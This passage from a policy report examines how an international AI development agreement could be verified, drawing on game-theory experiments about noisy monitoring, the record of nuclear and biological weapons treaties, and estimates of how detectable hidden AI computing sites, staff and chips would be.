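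In the games that tested different error rates, cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 8. The results below come from the last four games of each session.

| Chance that the computer reverses a choice | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing | Estimated share using a strict trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 15% |
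| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 3% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 4% |

An error rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation, and a rate of 1/8 reduced it without eliminating it. Leniency helps explain why cooperation survived. At the higher rate, the computer reverses at least one of the two choices in 23 per cent of rounds. Two players who stopped cooperating for good at the first apparent defection would therefore do so after about four rounds on average, even if neither ever meant to defect. If they waited for two bad rounds in a row, cooperation would last about 22 rounds, much longer than the average game.

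Leniency also raised expected earnings. At an error rate of 1/8, a player who punished only after two successive defections could expect about 29.7 units per game against the mix of strategies in the experiment, compared with 24.0 for a strict trigger strategy and 21.0 for constant defection. Even so, an estimated 23 per cent of players always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperation and so never discovered that it would have earned them more. A government convinced that its rival will cheat could likewise fail to discover the benefits of cooperation.

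The students were less lenient when cooperation was worth less. When it gave the partner only 3 units instead of 8, fewer than a third continued to cooperate after a first defection, and overall cooperation was 32 per cent. With that payoff, the only equilibrium is constant defection. Students who were more generous when given a chance to give money to a stranger were no more lenient than the rest. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that leniency was mainly a strategic choice. This makes it more relevant to governments than if it had come from kindness.

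But a rival can exploit leniency. If one player always waits for two defections in a row before punishing, the other can alternate between defecting and cooperating and never be punished, except as a result of errors. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that alternating would earn more against the lenient strategy than the lenient strategy earns against itself, at every benefit level they tested with a 1/8 error rate. They found no significant use of alternation, perhaps because the students had little time to discover it. An intelligence service would have years to study how many violations the other side would overlook.

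Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the main study in 2016. This is the only attempt listed in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, the study's entry in FORRT's database of replications.

### When each side has its own evidence

In both experiments, the two players saw the same evidence. Game theorists call it private monitoring when each player sees only its own evidence, as states that rely on secret intelligence often do. In theory, private monitoring makes cooperation much harder to sustain.

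*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared private monitoring with perfect and public monitoring while keeping expected payoffs the same. The 206 participants, at New York University, played a game with a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. One group had perfect monitoring, and the other two saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring each player saw only the signal about their partner.

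| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after own cooperation and a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share using a strict trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session. Surprisingly, people cooperated as much under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring, where signals were always right, and they cooperated more when signals were public but noisy.

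With public signals, the students obtained about 58 per cent of the benefit of constant cooperation, since the share of the benefit obtained in this game equals the rate of cooperation. A strict trigger strategy would have secured only 37 per cent, because at least one of the two signals is wrong in 19 per cent of rounds. With perfect monitoring, a strict trigger could have secured the whole benefit, but the students obtained only 46 per cent. An estimated 31 per cent of players in that condition always defected, and better evidence can't make players cooperate if they have already decided not to.

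Under private monitoring, about a fifth of players appear to have kept a running score. They added a point for each good signal and subtracted one for each bad signal, within limits, and cooperated as long as the score wasn't negative. A government could similarly judge the whole pattern of evidence instead of reacting to each report.

In the journal version of their paper, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from noisy monitoring. People also seem to adjust to the quality of their evidence. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama found that players with less accurate private signals cooperated less but also reacted less strongly to a bad signal.

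Companies with large sums at stake have been less willing to rely on private evidence. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures with each other. This strengthens the case for joint inspection reports, even though the students cooperated without shared evidence.

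Shared evidence can be especially useful if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a fault in a monitoring system always affects both countries' readings at once. If both countries are complying, their readings will either both be clean or both show a violation. If only one reading shows a violation, at least one country has cheated, but the readings don't establish which. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a repeated prisoner's dilemma to study whether people can use links between noisy signals in this way. Designers of AI monitoring could make these comparisons easier by installing the same equipment in both countries.

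### Fast responses and late explanations

Responding quickly leaves a cheater less time to profit, but when signals are noisy, it can also mean punishing someone on too few signals. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested both effects in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, using a laboratory market where players chose how much to produce and saw only a noisy price. They varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Being able to react quickly no longer helped players cooperate when monitoring was imperfect.

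If an AI agreement relies on devices that report every day, the parties could therefore still require several consistent reports before suspending transfers.

In an older experiment that Aoyagi and Fréchette describe, Timothy Cason and Feisal Khan found no significant difference in contributions to a common fund when players learned of each other's choices late instead of immediately. But those players could not gain a permanent advantage during the delay, whereas a laggard might gain one by reaching transformative AI.

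In the other experiment, Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder occasionally altered the payoffs that players saw. Players cooperated more when the experimenters later revealed the changes. An alarm may therefore be worth investigating even after a government has responded to it, because proof that the alarm was false could help the parties resume their agreement.

### From cents to an irreversible loss

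Students in these experiments risked far less than governments would in an AI agreement. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's game, a student who cooperated with a defector earned one point (1.7 cents) less than by defecting too, and could expect a new partner a few minutes later. A government that overlooked a covert project might lose the race for transformative AI and never get another chance.

The students also had time to learn. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, average payoffs were almost the same at every noise level in the first game but differed greatly by the third. Aoyagi and colleagues found that players in their first game were 23 to 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one. By the last game, the difference was 51 to 59 points. Governments would be playing for the first time, and they would not know the error rates or payoffs, which the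 experimenters had explained to the students.

If a loss could be permanent, the right amount of leniency depends on how quickly a violation can succeed. Suppose an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a covert project in each period and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the other side complies. A government could respond to the first alarm or wait for a second.

| | Respond to first alarm | Wait for second alarm |
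|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishing an innocent party within ten periods | 40% | 9% |
| Chance of responding to a three-period project in time | 88% | 50% |
| Chance of responding to a six-period project in time | 98% | 89% |

If the project takes six periods, waiting greatly reduces the risk of punishing an innocent party and only slightly raises the risk of responding too late, but if it takes three, waiting lets half of all projects succeed. A government with a short response window can still be somewhat lenient by answering the first alarm with a reversible step, such as delaying one transfer while inspectors investigate, and restarting the race only if the evidence gets stronger.

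## The record of nuclear and biological weapons agreements

Governments have had to deal with suspected cheating on nuclear and biological weapons agreements without second chances. The closest precedent for a technology-sharing agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### Was the treaty a trade?

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of states with nuclear weapons might rise steeply within a decade. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries have become capable of building the weapons but only nine have them. They attribute this partly to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and partly to other causes, such as alliance guarantees.

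The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated mainly with each other, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Some of the objectors were especially important because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could develop nuclear weapons within ten years.

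The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Two articles addressed the objections. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

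Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The nuclear powers made concessions because several other countries could soon have built a bomb, and most countries without one were far enough from it to consider civilian technology a fair exchange for not building one. Unlike in the model, the leaders had already won the race when they made the offer.

The political scientist Dane Swango disagrees that the treaty was a trade. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews his argument that Article IV placed very little burden on the United States. The US government was already helping other countries with civilian nuclear power where this suited its wider interests, and it continued to do so without reserving its help for countries that joined the treaty.

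Jane Vaynman adds in the same review that civilian nuclear technology was most attractive to countries without any, while the superpowers worried most about countries that already had it. Some of the more advanced countries sold nuclear technology and could have lost their commercial advantage if they had been obliged to share it.

The two readings are closer than they seem. Swango himself writes that allies and non-aligned states refused to join such an unequal system unless they received something in return. The promise of technology could therefore have helped get the treaty signed even if the United States never intended to change its policy.

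Promising nuclear technology can persuade countries to sign a treaty without deterring them from cheating. A country that can get reactors outside the treaty has less to lose by breaking it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had this weakness at first. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2020), cited by Stafford and Trager, found that most major suppliers did not require countries to join non-proliferation agreements as a condition of their help until after India's 1974 nuclear test.

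### How much missing material matters

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, do not aim to account for every gram of nuclear material. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses during manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the explosive.

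The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The table combines these figures with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. Those goals applied to countries where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
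|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds such as oxides | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Even inspectors who met these goals could be too late. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have the bomb components ready in ten days, while inspectors might take a month to notice. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested everything else, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Even so, for the most dangerous materials, there would be very little time to respond unless intelligence services noticed the preparations.

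Inspectors usually check a sample of items. The IAEA's common settings aim for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection, called low, medium and high. If a store holds *N* containers and a state would have to empty *D* of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number to check is

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

where *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would need to empty four of them to get 8 kg.

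| Setting | Containers checked | Chance of finding a diversion of four | Chance of finding a diversion of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 88 | 90% | 44% |
| Medium | 32 | 50% | 16% |
| Low | 11 | 20% | 6% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single empty container among 200, inspectors would have to check 180. Verifying compliance therefore requires checking many more containers than looking for large-scale cheating does. The chance of detection is lower if the inspectors' instruments sometimes fail to identify an empty container.

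A factory that processes nuclear material in bulk is harder to check, because some material always seems to be missing or left over when the operator's measurements are added up. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, and the measurements have a standard error of 1 per cent, or 8 kg. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate at around 1 per cent. At that rate, the loss of a full significant quantity, which is also 8 kg, would raise an alarm only 9 per cent of the time. The loss would have to be about 29 kg to have a 90 per cent chance of raising one.

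A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the upper end of the range in the 2001 glossary, would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss to 26 per cent. Besides checking the accounts, the agency uses seals, cameras and surprise inspections, which can catch a diversion that the measurements would miss.

Other safeguards rules also work by threshold. States can ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities of nuclear material in instruments, and the full procedures don't apply to uranium mines. But the IAEA tries to prevent states from splitting a large diversion into small ones by looking for "protracted diversion", in which small removals add up to a significant quantity between stocktakings.

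The agency aims for credible assurance and accepts that it can't offer absolute assurance. It expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but considers the size of that effect essentially impossible to measure.

### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but was not required to accept international inspections.

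India had not joined the NPT, so its nuclear test did not violate the treaty, but the case shows how a laggard can turn civilian help into a weapons capability. The device reportedly contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which is less than one significant quantity. Western governments knew about the reactor and the plant that separated the plutonium. They did not know that India had decided to test or when the test would happen, and they learned of the explosion when India announced it.

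The suppliers then tightened their rules. The United States pushed for what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on conditions for nuclear sales. Gavin and colleagues recount that West Germany and France had been competing for contracts by offering sensitive technology and looser safeguards. The group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, made this harder. The United States and Canada also pressed Italy and Japan to ratify the NPT.

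India remains outside the treaty. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA still applies safeguards there only to specified materials and facilities, as it does in Israel and Pakistan.

### Iraq between inspections

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted regular inspections. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

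Iraq's nuclear programme employed thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. Its main method of enriching uranium used large electromagnets to separate the atoms by mass. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and later published much of the information about it, but few analysts expected anyone to revive such an inefficient process. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, while inspectors later found about twenty.

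Iraq's defeat in the war exposed the programme. The UN Security Council gave inspectors powers that no country would have accepted voluntarily, and an Iraqi defector told Western officials about the electromagnets. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors found a large collection of documents that September.

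Iraq had enriched very little uranium by then, so it had not yet changed the strategic position. But after invading Kuwait in 1990, it also prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to make one bomb quickly, before inspectors could stop it. Other countries learned about this plan in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. Inspectors had regularly confirmed that the fuel was still there, but their inspections could not have revealed what Iraq intended to do with it after they left.

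Until 1993, the IAEA mainly checked whether a country's declarations were correct. It then also tried to establish whether they were complete. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cotton cloths and analysing the dust, because microscopic particles can show what people have done in a building.

Countries can choose whether to accept the protocol. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, of which 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. An EU statement to the agency's board in 2026 still gave the number of fully cleared states as 75. The rest are not necessarily cheating, because the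 agency needs time and cooperation to reach a conclusion. But nearly thirty years after the reform, the question Iraq raised, whether a country has undeclared nuclear material, remains open for most countries.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors analyzed samples of the plutonium and the waste and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also pointed to two hidden waste sites.

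The inspectors could tell that North Korea's declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for one or two bombs. When the IAEA asked to inspect the waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The new methods had worked well, producing evidence within a year of the first inspections, but the agency had no way to make a suspect government give inspectors access.

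The United States and North Korea settled the crisis in 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons. The deal resembles a two-party technology-sharing agreement more closely than the NPT does. Inspectors stayed at the frozen reactor, and the suppliers could withhold the oil and the new reactors if North Korea cheated.

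North Korea obeyed the freeze while secretly acquiring the means to enrich uranium, with help from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 2002, American officials accused it of cheating, based mainly on its purchases. Both sides then did roughly what a trigger strategy prescribes. The United States and its partners stopped supplying oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and went back to producing plutonium. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In 2010, it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant with around 2,000 centrifuges.

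Detection therefore led to punishment but did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The freeze had kept its existing fuel rods intact, so it could resume its weapons program almost where it had left off. For the United States, punishing the violation brought back the danger the agreement had contained. Some American officials had also disliked the agreement from the start, and the new reactors were years behind schedule, so North Korea could argue that the other side was withholding what it had promised. A laggard in Stafford and Trager's model might similarly suspect a leader that missed a transfer.

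The IAEA can also lose track of material it has already counted. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency called for full inspections to resume and said that the status of Iran's enriched uranium needed urgent attention (IAEA, 2025).

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even large-scale cheating can be hard to detect. The Soviet Union was one of the three countries entrusted with keeping the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of biological weapons and came into force in March 1975. At about that time, the Soviet government was expanding its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the whole programme probably employed tens of thousands of people, with some estimates as high as 60,000, at dozens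 of laboratories, factories and test sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Outsiders saw signs of the programme. Satellites photographed buildings that might have been weapons plants, but factories for vaccines or pesticides can look similar. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

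In Stafford and Trager's Hidden Research model, an accident like this proves that the laggard has cheated. But experts argued about the cause of this one for more than a decade. Some respected Western scientists found the story about the meat plausible, since people do catch anthrax that way. The dispute was settled only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and researchers showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

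Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat, confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it after moving to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's information led Britain and the United States to confront Soviet leaders in private. Visits to a few sites followed in 1991, but the hosts concealed what they could, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

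The programme ran for 175 months between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. A detection rate of one finding every 31 months on average deters a breakout at the start of Gan's AI pause. At that rate, the programme would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of staying hidden that long. The comparison is rough, since Western governments suspected something from 1979 and might have learned more with inspectors, but it is strong evidence against relying on a programme's size alone to expose it.

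Stafford and Trager expect hiring and purchasing to give a large project away. Much of this activity was visible in the Soviet case, but it had an innocent explanation. The Soviet state could also keep secrets unusually well because it owned the suppliers, controlled the newspapers and could stop employees from travelling. A covert AI project that had to buy foreign chips would be easier to detect, but one that relied on domestic suppliers and looked like an ordinary commercial data centre might be nearly as hard to identify as a weapons plant that looked like a vaccine factory.

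### Making any violation a plain warning

The first plans for controlling nuclear energy tried to remove this kind of ambiguity. In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a proposal written largely by advisers under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could monitor national nuclear industries, since the same plants could serve both peaceful and military purposes.

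They proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that produced material suitable for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. If a country opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant, nobody would have to prove what it was for, because the activity itself would be forbidden.

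The plan aimed to reduce false alarms without making detection harder, and to lengthen the response window. A government that wanted a bomb would have to break the rules at the mine or seize an international plant, and other countries would see this well before it had one.

The NPT took the opposite course by allowing a country to enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as it accepts safeguards and has no military purpose. Vaynman calls this a built-in gap because a country can come close to building a bomb without violating the treaty, then finish quickly. She suggests that the United States accepted the gap partly because it underestimated how soon others would master the centrifuge. British officials worried that centrifuges might allow a country to enrich uranium "in a garage or cellar", and considered revising the treaty before it was finished.

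The 1946 proposal was never tried. Bernard Baruch, who presented a modified version to the United Nations in June, wanted to punish violators without allowing any country a veto. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. The talks had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) suggests that the failure had more than enough causes, including mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The American government had lost hope by the middle of 1946.

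An AI agreement could borrow the idea by reserving the most dangerous research for one jointly run laboratory. Any other large project of the same kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead the development of AI, that the knowledge is already widespread, and that AI has far more economic uses than nuclear technology had in 1946. Governments would have to forbid much more commercial activity to make violations equally obvious. The United States was also being asked to give up a nuclear monopoly, and no country has a monopoly in AI.

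### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

India's nuclear test raised a broader doubt about technology sharing. If civilian technology brings a country closer to the bomb, offering it in exchange for restraint may make cheating easier.

Several statistical studies support the concern that peaceful nuclear assistance can contribute to the spread of weapons. Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that countries receiving the most sensitive kinds of help, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century and found that even ordinary civilian help made countries more likely to start weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) reported a similar link for technical assistance from the IAEA.

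Fuhrmann also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, and Gibbons argues that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some countries to join. Sharing can therefore make a weapon easier to build, but it can also bring the recipient into an agreement not to build one. Stafford and Trager consider civilian help an important reason why Egypt and Ukraine gave up developing or keeping nuclear weapons.

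Sharing centrifuge technology had both effects. Britain shared its centrifuge work with West Germany and the Netherlands around 1970, partly to make it harder for West Germany to divert enriched uranium to weapons. The United States supported the project because it expected the arrangement to make West Germany more likely to sign the NPT, which West Germany did. The parties kept to the deal, but Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor to the project, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s. His network later sold the technology to North Korea and others.

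A large relative effect can be small in absolute terms, because very few countries start weapons programmes. Suppose a country without help has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting one each year, and help triples that chance. Over 30 years, the country's total risk would be about 9 per cent with help, compared with 3 per cent without it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many countries receive help and how many of them would have pursued weapons without an agreement.

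It is also hard to tell whether nuclear assistance causes weapons programmes, because countries that want a bomb have a special reason to ask for nuclear technology. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want a bomb. Sixteen of those 20 obtain help, compared with 24 of the other 80. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, whether they get help or not, and none of the others do. Eight of the 40 countries that got help would then have started a programme, compared with two of the 60 that did not, even though the help had no effect.

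| | Countries | Weapons programmes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Received no help | 60 | 2 | 3% |

Countries that received help are six times as likely to start a programme in this example, even though the help has no effect. Researchers try to correct for such differences by comparing countries with similar rivals, wealth and industry, but they can't observe what a government privately wants. The same problem affects the apparent success of the NPT. Governments with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by joining, so members would have fewer weapons programmes even if the treaty didn't change any government's decisions.

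Kroenig's finding has the most plausible causal explanation, because a country that receives an enrichment plant has skipped one of the hardest steps towards a bomb. It implies that the content of the transfers matters more than their number. Similarly, before each transfer, a leader in AI would need to ask how much the shared discovery would help the laggard resume the forbidden research.

### The cases nobody can count

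This record includes only the failures that came to light, so it may omit programmes that stayed small or that governments quietly abandoned. Iraq's failure was exposed after it lost a war, the Soviet Union's after officials defected, and India's when it announced its own test. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the NPT, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the bombs two years later. If it had said nothing, outsiders might still be arguing about whether the bombs had existed.

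This also distorts estimates of how long detection takes. The average delay among known violations is probably too short because it leaves out undetected ones. Successes are missing too, because a government that decided against cheating has no reason to say so, and intelligence services often keep quiet about how they stopped a programme.

Governments also choose which agreements to sign. If they refuse deals in which they expect to be cheated, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model, treaties exist mainly where the parties thought they could check compliance or tolerate some cheating. The biological weapons ban is an example of tolerating the risk, since the United States had already given up such weapons in 1969, before it had any agreement with Moscow. We therefore can't infer from the record how often rivals would cheat on an agreement they now consider too risky to sign.

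There are also very few comparable cases. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the negotiations of the 1940s as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. The NPT's 190 or so members share the same rules, inspectors and few powerful sponsors, and the end of the Cold War and changes in suppliers' policies each affected many of them at once. They therefore provide much less independent evidence than 190 separate cases would. None of them was a superpower that had promised to let its main rival reach a decisive technology first.

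## How large a hidden AI project must be before it can be found

The Soviet biological weapons programme casts doubt on Stafford and Trager's expectation that hiring and purchases would expose large-scale cheating. Large AI projects leave different traces from a biological weapons programme, and researchers have begun to estimate how large a project must be before outsiders would notice it.

### Buildings and electricity

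Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale AI development needs so many of them (UN, 2025). Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A government could generate this power off the public grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce similar amounts. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. If that trend continued, the same computing capacity would need about 51 megawatts after two years and 12 after five.

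*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) rates how well different methods would find sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. Its ratings for three physical methods follow.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
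| Electricity records | Help from the utility | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of these, if the owner conceals the site | As above | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Satellites find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

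The evidence for the threshold is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The number of candidates also grows quickly as the search includes smaller sites. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

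A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites would produce ten false suspects among 1,000 large data centres, few enough for inspectors to visit. It would produce 200 among 20,000 smaller ones, and inspectors would also have to consider millions of ordinary commercial buildings that use as much electricity as a small data centre.

Sites are harder to find if their owners try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a leading model. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines this question.

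A cheater can also spread the work over many small sites, and developers are getting better at training models this way. But each extra site raises the risk of exposure. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering any given site each year, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten sites in a year. They would then have to work out that the site was part of a larger project.

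### People who might talk

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect a covert project. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI systems, so an intelligence service might notice if some of them disappeared from their usual work. Scher also suggests rewarding informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

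If each employee of a covert project has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any year, a staff of 500 has a 39 per cent chance of exposing it within a year, and a staff of 50 has a 5 per cent chance.

The true rate could be much lower. If the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 30,000 people on average, they had worked about 440,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. At one decisive informant per 440,000 person-years, a staff of 500 would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing their project each year. A country whose scientists travel freely and change employers would find it harder to keep the secret, but the range shows how little we know about the reliability of this warning.

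Hiring may also become a weaker sign of a covert project. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project needs both experts and chips today, but it will need only chips if AI systems can do the research.

Making the research illegal would discourage many people from taking part. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That figure is more plausible for companies and academics than for a government project, because a government would not prosecute its own staff for following orders.

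### How much a small site could do

How much an undetected site matters depends on how much computing a dangerous result requires. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach these limits, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum.

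| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

If AI projects become dangerous at 10^27 operations, a cheater needs a site with about 100,000 H100-equivalents to reach that threshold within a year, and has a fair chance of being caught. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is enough if the threshold is 10^24, and analysts could not distinguish it from a hotel in satellite images.

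Better methods gradually reduce the computing needed for a given result. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in five years, and a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could produce it in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

### Counting every chip

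Inspectors can compare the number of chips that manufacturers have made with the number they can locate, instead of searching for buildings. This should work well for new chips, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or stop production if tracking failed.

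Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

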